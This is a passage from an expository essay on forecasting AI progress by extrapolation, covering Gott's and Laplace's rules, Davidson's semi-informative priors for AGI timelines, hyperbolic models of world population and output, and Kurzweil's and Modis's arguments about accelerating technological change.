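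Caves thinks Gott's reasoning goes wrong once we learn how old something is. If something is in progress and we have no idea when it started, we are equally likely to be anywhere in its life. When we learn its age, we learn only that it didn't end sooner, so we should rule out the shorter lifetimes and keep the relative probabilities we had for the rest. Gott's formula is correct only if those earlier probabilities implied that half of the things that reach any given age go on to reach twice that age. Caves thinks this assumption is reasonable only when we can't identify any time scale for the thing, such as a human lifespan or the length of a timer.

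An earlier critic, Buch, objected that the probabilities behind the rule don't add up to one. Gott replied that they do once lifetimes shorter than the present age are excluded, and Caves agrees. Gott also conceded that the rule fails for something like a radioactive atom, whose chance of decaying in the next minute is known and never changes. He said he meant it for cases where that chance is unknown.

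A better justification for the rule assumes that a trend has a constant yearly rate of ending and that every possible rate is equally likely. The longer the trend lasts, the more likely it is that the rate is low. If it has lasted *t* years, the probability that it lasts at least *T* more is exactly *t*/(*t* + *T*). This doesn't require assuming that we observe the trend at a random point in its life. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* cites the philosopher Toby Ord for the more general point that many different mechanisms produce Lindy's law, which makes it a useful guide when we know little about lifespans.

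Caves also collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department and picked the six over ten years old. For each, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that his rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. Caves (2008) later reported that all six dogs had died.

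Gott preferred to test the rule on large groups. In a later paper on space colonies, he reports that his 95% intervals were right for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, with one case undecided. Caves would also have predicted this good result. On an arbitrary date, some leaders are near the start of their time in office and others near the end, so the errors roughly cancel out. The test doesn't show that the rule works for one particular leader whose time in office so far is known, and the AI trend is a single case of that kind.

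### How things actually end

Gott's rule implies that the yearly risk of ending is one divided by the age, so it halves whenever the age doubles. *A Universal Lifetime Distribution for Multi-Species Systems* (2015) reviews several sets of lifetime data, which show more varied patterns of risk. For products in a Japanese convenience-store chain, the risk falls more slowly, as one divided by the square root of their age. Japanese firms that went bankrupt in 1997 fit a constant risk. For films, the risk of disappearing rises with age.

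These differences matter mainly for long forecasts. Suppose we agree that the AI trend has an even chance of lasting seven more years but think its risk of ending is constant. The chance that it ends within two years is then 18%, compared with 22% under the rule. The chance that it lasts another 21 years is 12.5% instead of 25%, and another 63 years, 0.2% instead of 10%. So Alexander's 22% is fairly robust if we accept the median, but the rule is unreliable for the second half of the century.

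Caves adds that current information about a thing is usually a better guide to its future than its age. We would judge a magazine's prospects from its subscriptions and accounts. People can estimate the supply of the money, chips and electricity that AI scaling depends on, so Gott's rule is a fallback for those who distrust such estimates.

### Laplace's rule

Gott's rule can also be applied to something that hasn't happened yet. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had gone 79 years without winning baseball's World Series, so the rule gave them a 9/88, or 10%, chance of winning by 2005. Caves points out that if every team had an equal chance each year, their chance would have been 26%. They won in 2005. One win proves little, but the number of teams was clearly useful information.

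A much older rule for such cases comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The formula follows from treating every possible chance of success as equally likely before the first trial. Norton recounts how Laplace used it to calculate that, if the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, the odds are about 1.8 million to one that it will rise tomorrow.

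Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Laplace's rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. Karnofsky used this Open Philanthropy report to estimate his burden of proof. Researchers usually date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 they had tried for 64 years without building AGI. The rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by 2036.

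Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that quickly. The result also depends on how we divide up time. With two-year trials, the chance of success in the first decade falls to 83%, and with one-month trials it rises to 99%.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, propose a correction for the problem of dividing up time. After *n* years without a success, their version gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m*) that one will occur in the next *m* years, which is Gott's formula again. But the formula is still too optimistic, because when *n* is zero it makes success certain within any period, however short.

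### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's solution is to choose a realistic chance of success for the first trial. If that chance is *p*, we can proceed as if we had already seen one success and 1/*p* − 1 failures before the work began. With *p* = 1/300, that means one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. After *n* real failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 1/*p*). Multiplying the chances of failure for *m* trials in a row and subtracting the result from one gives

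chance of success in the next *m* trials = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1)

By the end of 2021, 65 years had passed without AGI, and 15 years remained until the end of 2036. With *p* = 1/300, the chance of AGI by then is 15/(65 + 15 + 299) = 15/379, or about 4%. Laplace's rule is the special case in which *p* = 1/2.

The 65 real failures have lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/365. If we thought at first that AGI might well take centuries, we shouldn't be surprised that it has taken more than 65 years. So someone who gives AGI a much lower chance than 4% can't justify it by the failures alone, and must have started with a very low *p*.

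The choice of *p* matters far more, and Davidson admits that his arguments for it are fairly weak. He considered several groups of comparable cases:

- Scientists and engineers have often achieved ambitious goals. Eleven examples took a median of 75 years, but he had picked successful cases, so he settled on 1/300 as a conservative estimate.
- Researchers in 2020 were working on perhaps ten technologies that could transform the world, and he expected fewer than one in twenty of these to succeed within a decade. This suggests a *p* below 1/100.
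- Notable mathematical conjectures have had a chance of about 1/170 of being resolved in any given year, though he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

If *p* is 1/100 the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to about 9%, and if it is 1/1,000 the chance falls to 1.5%.

The start date matters much less than it does under Gott's rule, because the 299 imaginary failures outweigh a few decades of real ones. With *p* = 1/300, starting in 1945 gives 4.1% and starting in 2000 gives 4.8%. Counting every year since 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would reduce the chance to 0.2%. But very little research happened in most of those years, and when Davidson gave less weight to years with less technological progress, the figure rose to about 3%.

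### Counting effort instead of years

The same reasoning suggests counting research instead of years. Davidson's second version treats each 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI as one trial. He assumed that this total was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, which he took as typical. AI therefore gets about two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field. That is like having 159 years of failure behind us and 40 years of attempts ahead, which gives a probability of 40/(159 + 40 + 299), or about 8%. Increasing past failures and future attempts by the same factor raises the probability because the 299 imaginary failures stay the same.

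His third version treats each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI training run as a trial. He therefore had to decide how much computation to count as equivalent to a given amount of research. One clue came from image recognition, where better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 44 in seven years. The requirement halved about five and a half times while total research roughly doubled. He also had to guess how much the largest training run would cost by 2036, and tried both $100 million and $100 billion. From these inputs and some speculative comparisons with the human brain and evolution, he reached a central estimate of 15%.

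The table shows Davidson's 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036. The low, central and high columns correspond to a *p* of 1/1,000, 1/300 and 1/100 per year of ordinary research.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

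To combine these versions, Davidson chose weights by intuition, giving each an initial 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. This produced the probabilities of AGI that Karnofsky quoted, 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with plausible ranges of 1% to 18% and 5% to 35%.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the method, argues that there was never a clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could sensibly estimate, and calls the result useless. Davidson accepts that research isn't a series of independent attempts, but says the trials are just a way of spreading probability over the total effort AGI might need. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances at first, but after a few decades they agreed with his main model to within a factor of two. This answers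 the complaint about trials, but *p* must still be chosen by judgement.

### Two forecasts from the same habit

Both rules assume that things will mostly go on as they have, but the forecast depends on what we apply them to. Gott's rule gives the seven-year-old AI trend a 7/17, or 41%, chance of lasting at least ten more years. If we apply it instead to the roughly 70 years without AGI, the chance that AGI arrives within ten years is 10/80, or 12.5%. Davidson's calendar-year version, with *p* = 1/300, puts that chance at 2.6%.

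These figures are compatible only if ten more years of the trend probably wouldn't produce AGI. Someone who is sure that ten more years would be enough has to give AGI at least a 41% chance and reject the lower figures. A sceptic who accepts the lower figures has to expect the trend to end before then or believe that AGI would take longer even if it continued. Neither rule estimates how much further AI has to go.

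Neither rule uses the acceleration itself. Gott's formula gives the same answer for a seven-year-old trend whether AI capability has been doubling every four months or every four years. Davidson's second and third versions account for how quickly research and computation are growing, but not for what they have achieved. Davidson lists this as a weakness of his method and recognises that some people will consider the missing evidence the most important kind. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, his calendar-year version will put the chance of getting it in the following 15 years at 3.9%, compared with 4.0% five years earlier, however much AI has improved.

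## Long-run records of population and output

To extrapolate the acceleration itself, researchers need a long record of it, and the longest records are estimates of world population and economic output. Both have grown superexponentially over the last ten thousand years, with doubling times falling from millennia to decades. Several researchers have fitted curves to these estimates, and most of the curves reach infinity this century.

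### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted one of these curves to world population. They started from a theory of why people might differ from fruit flies. Most animals compete for food and space, so crowding slows their growth and the population levels off. People can communicate and cooperate, and a larger population may do this better, so its growth rate might rise with its size. The authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found that the growth rate had been almost exactly proportional to the number of people. That gives a simple formula:

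population ≈ 179 billion ÷ years left until doomsday

Each doubling takes half of the time remaining before the population becomes infinite. The best fit put that date at 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the population figures of his time, and Charlemagne to within 300.

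The formula gives a population of about 1.7 trillion for early October 2026, five weeks before its predicted doomsday. The actual population is a little over 8 billion. The economist David Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

The failure of the 1960 forecast took a long time to show. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. By then the formula required growth of 3% a year, which the world has never reached, and the growth rate had been falling for a quarter of a century. In the 1960s population had grown faster than the formula required, and this early lead hid the slowdown. Anyone testing an accelerating trend should therefore check its growth rate as well as its level.

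The margin of five and a half years was also misleading. It measured how precisely the data fixed the date if population kept following the curve, not the chance that it wouldn't. The same curve, extended backwards, puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so the authors knew it couldn't hold at all times. Roodman thinks they chose Friday the 13th as a joke, but they also argued seriously for limiting families to about two children.

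### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave an economic explanation of the pattern based on two assumptions. The first is that ideas are "nonrival", meaning one farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop anyone else from using it. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can use what they invent. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population. When people learn to grow more food, more of them survive, and the population grows until incomes fall back to near subsistence. More people therefore produce more ideas, which in turn support more people. The model predicts that the growth rate of population will be proportional to its level, as in the doomsday equation.

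The next table uses Kremer's population series, as the economist Brad DeLong summarises it in a text quoted by Equitable Growth. The growth rates are calculated from the population figures.

| Period | Population at start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million BC to 10,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0004% |
| 10,000 BC to 1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
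| AD 1 to 1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
| 1750 to 1850 | 720 million | 0.5% |
| 1850 to 1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.8% |
| 1900 to 1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.7% |
| 1950 to late 1990s | 2.5 billion | 1.8% |

The growth rate rises about five thousandfold from the top of the table to the bottom, so no exponential curve could fit the whole record. But the rise isn't steady. Growth was slower in the first millennium AD than in the millennium before it, although the population had more than tripled, and it remained below the earlier rate between 1000 and 1500.

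Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with each other and found that those with larger initial populations went on to have faster technological change and population growth. This is better evidence for the loop than a curve fitted to one history, because it comes from several separate cases. But there were only a few of these societies, and they differed in other ways.

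### A sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that history was one smooth acceleration. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) modelled world product since two million BC as a series of exponential "modes", each with a constant doubling time. In his preferred version, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The industrial mode took over so gradually that it would not contribute more than farming until 2020. This model missed the data by an average of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004, but it also had more adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier.

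Each mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson calculated that if the next jump were about as large, the economy would double every one to three weeks. He dated the jump by assuming that the industrial mode would last for about as many doublings as earlier modes had. This gave dates from 1976 to 2120, depending on which earlier mode he used and how he counted doublings.

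In his model, growth can speed up with little warning, because a new mode can start as a tiny sector that grows very fast but barely affects total output until it is large. In his illustration, growth in 2041 is only 6% higher than usual (for example, 3.18% instead of 3%), and by 2047 the economy has multiplied by more than it had in the previous two million years. If history works like this, steady growth today is only weak evidence against an explosion in a few decades, and no evidence for one.

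Hanson refitted his models to data from before 1900 and compared their forecasts with the growth of world product in the twentieth century. World product grew by a factor of 37. A simpler version with four modes predicted 35, but the version he preferred predicted 22. Even the closer forecast wasn't a full out-of-sample test, because he had chosen the form of the model after seeing the whole record.

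When two modes contribute equally, Hanson's formula makes the growth rate the average of theirs, which implies growth of between 5% and 6% a year around 2020. The world economy actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Hanson's data suggested that it had been doubling about every 15 years (4.7% a year) in the late twentieth century, so growth has slowed since he wrote, while his model predicted that it would speed up.

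### Roodman's model

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, produced the most careful version of the smooth curve. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy and posted it as a preprint in May 2026, with the text and data of June 2020. His measure is gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. The core of his model is

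growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ

where *y* is GWP, *s* is a constant and the exponent *B* measures how strongly growth depends on size. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in the doomsday equation. Any *B* above 0 takes GWP to infinity at a finite date. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.05.

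The full model adds depreciation. It also adds random shocks, because a plague or a lucky invention can alter later growth, so each run gives a different history. In one run the economy takes off by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. Roodman fitted the model to GWP since 10,000 BC and ran it forward from 2019. The median date at which GWP became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability that it never would was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

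A simplified calculation shows where such dates come from. With *B* at 0.55, doubling the economy multiplies its growth rate by about 1.47, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. The last doubling took 19 years and ended in 2019. The next would take about 13 years, the one after that 9, then 6, then 4. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 years, so GWP would become infinite around 2060. This calculation leaves out the shocks and the depreciation, and it starts from the economy's actual recent pace. Roodman's model infers the pace from the size of the economy, so it gives an earlier date.

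The next table shows how much the date depends on the data. The first two rows are the 1960 curve and Hanson's hyperbola, and the others are Roodman's.

| Data used for the fit | Date of infinity |
|---|---|
| Population, AD 1 to 1958 | 2026 |
| World product, 2 million BC to about 2000 | 2004 |
| GWP, 10,000 BC to 2000 | 2031 |
| GWP, 10,000 BC to 2019 (preferred) | 2047 |
| GWP, 1 million BC to 2019 | 2041 |
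| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Population, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2175 |

Adding 19 years of data moved the projected explosion from 2031 to 2047, so it was only three years closer at the end of that time. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports similar instability in extrapolations from separate periods. Growth between 1300 and 1950 points to infinity in the late twentieth century, while growth between 500 and 1000 points to about 2100.

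### Where the model fails

Roodman also tested how well the model would have predicted each GWP figure from earlier data. For each date, he fitted the model only to the data before it, simulated many futures and checked where the real figure fell among them. If the model were right, the real figures would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Instead, GWP was above the 90th percentile at three consecutive dates, 1820, 1870 and 1913, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a break with the past and not a chance fluctuation. The four figures since 1990 were all at low percentiles, as recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implied.

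Other versions did worse. With a record starting a million years ago, Roodman's model gave a 98% chance that growth would never take off. When he fitted it to income per person, income in the typical simulated history had already exploded by 6600 BC.

Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, because innovations take time to spread and economies depend on natural resources that they can exhaust. When he added exhaustible resources to a related model, output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He reads the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could surge or crash, and he considers AI the most likely cause of a surge. This is more reasonable than taking 2047 literally, but it is a much weaker claim, because a forecast that growth might rise or fall sharply isn't a reason to expect a transformation through technology.

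Roodman also has a theoretical argument for taking acceleration seriously. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills, its output should double, as if a second copy of the economy had been built. If it doubles its technology as well, output quadruples. The larger output then allows more investment in all of these, and in Roodman's example output rises from 1 to 4 in one generation and to 36 in the next. Standard growth models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does. Roodman concludes that economists have assumed steady growth, whereas acceleration follows once richer societies can invest more in research.

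### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

The researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed this literature and concluded that the record is too poor, and history too varied, to support a smooth curve. For example, Roodman calculated GWP for 10,000 BC by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 each. Where income estimates were missing between then and 1500, he assumed that income had risen in step with population. His early GWP figures are therefore based mostly on population estimates.

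The population figures have few independent sources. Roodman took his from McEvedy and Jones (1978), as Kremer had for most of the same period. The economic historian Angus Maddison, the other main authority, relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Close agreement between the series is therefore weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems.

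Roodman tested whether errors in the historical data would change his forecast. He took margins of error from a climate-research database, which range from 1% for 2000 to 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC, and shifted the whole series down and then up by roughly these amounts. The median date of the explosion moved only to 2050 and 2043, respectively. The forecast therefore changes little if the early figures are all too high or all too low, but he didn't test errors that differ from one century to the next, which matter more for Garfinkel's other objection.

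Garfinkel objects that growth accelerated in episodes rather than gradually. He cites radiocarbon studies that suggest distinct accelerations in several regions when people there took up farming, and the industrial revolution looks like another episode. He doubts that we can tell whether growth was already speeding up in the centuries before the industrial revolution. Kremer's figures support that doubt, because they show no higher growth in 1000–1500 than in the millennium before Christ. But the figure for AD 1 could be off by up to 75%, so they can't rule out a gradual acceleration either. Garfinkel also argues that Kremer's statistical results show little more than that the growth rate has risen, which a few jumps would explain as well as a gradual acceleration would.

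Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to size, which means a *B* of 1. This was a fair test of Kremer, whose estimates were 1.03 and 1.22. But Roodman's own estimate is 0.55, and the important question for the future is whether *B* is above 0, since any positive value eventually leads to infinity. He also complained that critics rarely say what would count as a bad fit. Without assumptions about the size and pattern of the errors, any curve can be said to fit any data.

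He is right that rejecting a *B* of 1 doesn't refute acceleration. But a positive *B* doesn't refute Garfinkel, because two sudden jumps in growth with constant growth between them would also make *B* positive. The estimate shows that growth was faster when the economy was larger, but it can't show that size caused the increase every time or will do so again.

Roodman finds it plausible that growth accelerates in jumps, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that no more will come. He adds that jumps do little to support the sceptics, because Hanson's model is built from them and predicts an even more violent change. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky agrees that a history of separate growth modes would weaken his case only somewhat. But he admits there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a pattern.

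The estimated chance of another jump depends on whether we count years or doublings of the economy. There have been two jumps in about twelve thousand years, which suggests a chance of roughly 2% per century. Hanson gets much earlier dates because he counts doublings, which now happen quickly. By his preferred count, the next jump would have come in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial mode had lasted as long as farming or hunting. We can't tell from two past cases which way of counting is better.

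### Why the acceleration stopped

World economic growth rose until about 1960, when it reached as much as 5% a year, and has been lower since. The best explanation is that the feedback loop between population and ideas broke down. In Kremer's model, extra output supported a larger population. But from about 1880, families in the richest countries began having fewer children even as incomes rose, and most other countries later followed. This decline was part of the demographic transition, the shift from high to low birth and death rates. The worldwide average fell from almost five children per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half by the late 2010s. Extra output then raised incomes instead of increasing the population.

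Davidson, who examined Roodman's model for a report on economic growth, argues that this explains both halves of the record. If each improvement in technology takes more research than the last, a population growing at a constant rate can sustain technological progress at a constant rate, but not acceleration. Growth accelerates only if higher output also increases the population, which then produces further improvements faster. This was roughly true before the demographic transition but has not been true since. If population levels off, as forecasters expect, the same models predict that growth will gradually slow.

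A purely biological acceleration had to end anyway. AI Impacts points out that a population can't double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility. By 2020, the doomsday equation required a doubling about every three and a half years. *1960* (Alexander 2019) describes the slowdown in population growth as the event that "cancelled" the singularity.

Roodman raises a difficulty with this explanation. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year. If new ideas depend on the number of people, income growth should have slowed too. One answer is that a growing share of people went into research and had more education, which would have made up for slower population growth. That can't continue indefinitely, because the share can't exceed 100%. But Roodman has a point that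 no theory explains the steadiness as simply as the loop explains the earlier acceleration. He also notes that past slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation, and he can't rule out that the last century was a pause.

### What is left of the extrapolation

Davidson's most damaging observation is about Roodman's starting point. Because the model infers growth from the size of the economy, its median prediction for 2020 was growth of 7%, when the world had averaged about 3.5% over the previous 20 years and the richest economies about 2%. The size of this error matters because, for a curve of this kind, the time left until infinity is

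years left = 1 ÷ (*B* × current growth rate)

At 7% this gives 26 years, close to Roodman's median date. At 3.5% it gives 52 years, and at 2% it gives 91. Davidson made the correction in the full model and looked for the first year of "explosive growth", which he defined as more than 30% a year. The unadjusted model put the median at 2043. Matching the model to 3.5% growth moved the date to about 2075, and matching it to 2% moved it to between 2110 and 2140.

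He doesn't claim that the adjusted versions are better. If recent growth has been unusually slow, they overcorrect. They also still assume that growth will rise with the size of the economy, a relationship that hasn't held since the 1960s. A curve fitted only to recent decades would show no explosion.

Davidson considers it circular to use Roodman's curve to date the arrival of advanced AI, as some people have done by arguing that explosive growth is due by mid-century and only AI could cause it. The curve describes an economy in which more output leads to more people doing research, which stopped being true with the demographic transition. AI might restore this feedback loop, since people can build more computers when they have more money. But the curve can't be used to predict when that will happen, because it was fitted as though the loop had never broken. Davidson concludes that the model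 is useful for showing that growth could accelerate dramatically, but otherwise not very informative.

The long record bears out Karnofsky's point that constant growth is not the historical norm, since growth of a few percent a year is recent and earlier growth was much slower. But economic growth has since fallen well below the curve that the earlier acceleration implied.

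## Performance records of single technologies

Kurzweil's case for acceleration, the best known, is based on the records of particular technologies rather than on economic output. He relied above all on computers, whose doubling times he found to be getting shorter. These records are better data than estimates of ancient populations because engineers and manufacturers noted speeds and prices at the time. There are also enough of them to test how often a trend continues.

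### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil introduced his law in a 1999 book and explained it at more length in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). He argues that each technique for doing something follows an S-curve. When engineers have nearly exhausted one technique, they switch to another, which starts a new S-curve at a higher level. Together, these S-curves form a lasting exponential. He also argues that two feedback loops make the growth rate itself rise. People use each generation of tools to design the next, and they spend more on improving a technology as it becomes better value.

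Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The machines used five successive techniques: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. This is acceleration in the strict sense, because the doubling time itself shrank. Moore's law, the forecast by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, covers only the fifth technique. Kurzweil expected the law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

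Kurzweil also gives a small model in which computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power available. These two assumptions give exponential growth with a constant doubling time. To make the doubling time shrink, he adds a third assumption, that total spending on computers also grows exponentially. The acceleration therefore depends entirely on rising spending, and if spending levelled off because it had become a large share of the economy, the model would return to steady exponential growth. He also assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, but sustaining Moore's law has taken a growing research effort, which puts this assumption in doubt.

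Kurzweil has also narrowed the scope of the law. In 2001 he applied it to all technology and to biological evolution, and he claimed that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. By 2012, in a reply published with Modis's chapter *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he was limiting the law to the capacity and price-performance of information technologies, and he called examples such as economic output, car accidents and nuclear power irrelevant to it. The narrower law is easier to defend because he has a century of data for it. But if it doesn't cover economic output, showing that cheaper computing will transform the world requires a further argument.

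### Plots of milestones

To support the broader claim, Kurzweil relied on lists of milestones in the history of life and technology. The gaps between these milestones shrink from billions of years to decades towards the present. Part of his data came from Modis, who had combined lists from thirteen sources into 28 clusters of events from the Big Bang to the internet.

An obvious objection is that people remember recent events better. Modis raised it in the 2012 chapter, despite what he describes as the editor's vehement opposition, and thought that fading memory alone could produce the whole pattern. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison, or anyone living a thousand years from now, would agree.

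A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that important events have always happened at the same rate, and that the chance of a list-maker including one is inversely proportional to how long ago it happened. The list will then have the same number of events from 100 to 1,000 years ago, from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, and from 10,000 to 100,000 years ago. Events would seem to happen ten times as often in each period as in the earlier, longer one, although their actual rate never changed. A list-maker in 1850 would have found the same pattern leading up to 1850. In his reply to the chapter, Kurzweil discusses S-curves at length but doesn't answer this objection.

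In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) gives two answers of his own. He argues that people won't forget the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for much forgetting. The first answer works better for agriculture and writing than for the internet, because nobody can yet know which recent events will still seem important in a thousand years. The second creates a new problem, because Modis is fitting a curve with three adjustable numbers to six milestones, which have only five gaps between them.

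That curve is his alternative to Kurzweil's exponential. He assumes that all the milestones are equally important and that importance is the complexity an event adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity of each milestone is then one divided by the gap that follows it, so "rising complexity" means only that the gaps are shrinking. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) compares two curves fitted to the 28 milestones. They fit the past about equally well, except that the exponential overestimates the latest point, but their forecasts are very different. The exponential put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The logistic (the standard S-curve) implied that the gaps were about to lengthen and put the next two in 2033 and 2078.

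Modis first reported that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential curve had appeared. In 2025 he decided that AI had become a milestone in 2023. That was ten years earlier than his own curve predicted and fourteen years after the exponential's first milestone was due. Neither curve did well, and the exponential had also required four more milestones by 2023. He now expects the next milestone around 2050. The test would be more convincing if someone other than the forecaster decided what counts as a milestone. Of the 128 events in his latest list, 25 came from ChatGPT, whose suggestions he checked and edited.

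### Paul Allen's objection

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review* on different grounds. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to copy it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, unless science sped up enormously. He expected a "complexity brake" to slow researchers down instead as they learned how complicated the brain is.

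In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and hadn't dealt with the arguments in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Even in the essay, Kurzweil had called hardware necessary but not sufficient, and he had expected the software to come from scanning brains, eventually with microscopic robots in the blood vessels. In the 2012 reply to Modis, he gave figures for software progress. The mathematician Martin Grötschel had calculated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to that 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

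The example shows that software can improve faster than hardware on a well-defined problem. But it is only one benchmark, and Allen's complaint was that nobody understood intelligence well enough to define the problem. Since then, AI researchers have mostly taken his remaining option and built systems from scratch, training large neural networks without a detailed theory of the brain or the robots in the blood vessels. The obstacle he stressed has therefore held back progress less than he expected.

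### Testing extrapolation

Researchers can test how well simple extrapolation would have worked for many technologies rather than just one. They forecast each past figure from earlier data alone, a method called hindcasting, as Roodman did with world output.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, solar panels and beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data on each. They compared six formulas for predicting the cost of a unit of each product after inflation. Two of the six matter most here:

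- A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year.
- Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every time the total number ever produced doubles.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A formula combining the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

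The two laws perform similarly because production of these goods has grown roughly exponentially. If total production doubles every five years, "20% cheaper with every doubling" and "20% cheaper every five years" are the same rule. If production stopped growing, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but more slowly under Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues had few cases of shrinking production with which to tell the laws apart. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the errors of the two laws usually have the same sign and a similar size.

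In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) also asked how large the errors should be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The next table gives examples, with yearly percentages calculated from their estimates.

| Technology | Years of data | Average change in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% |
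| Hard disks | 20 | −44% |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% |
| Beer (Japan) | 18 | −3% |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% |
| Crude oil (excluded) | 23 | +1% |
| Nuclear electricity (excluded) | 20 | +14% |

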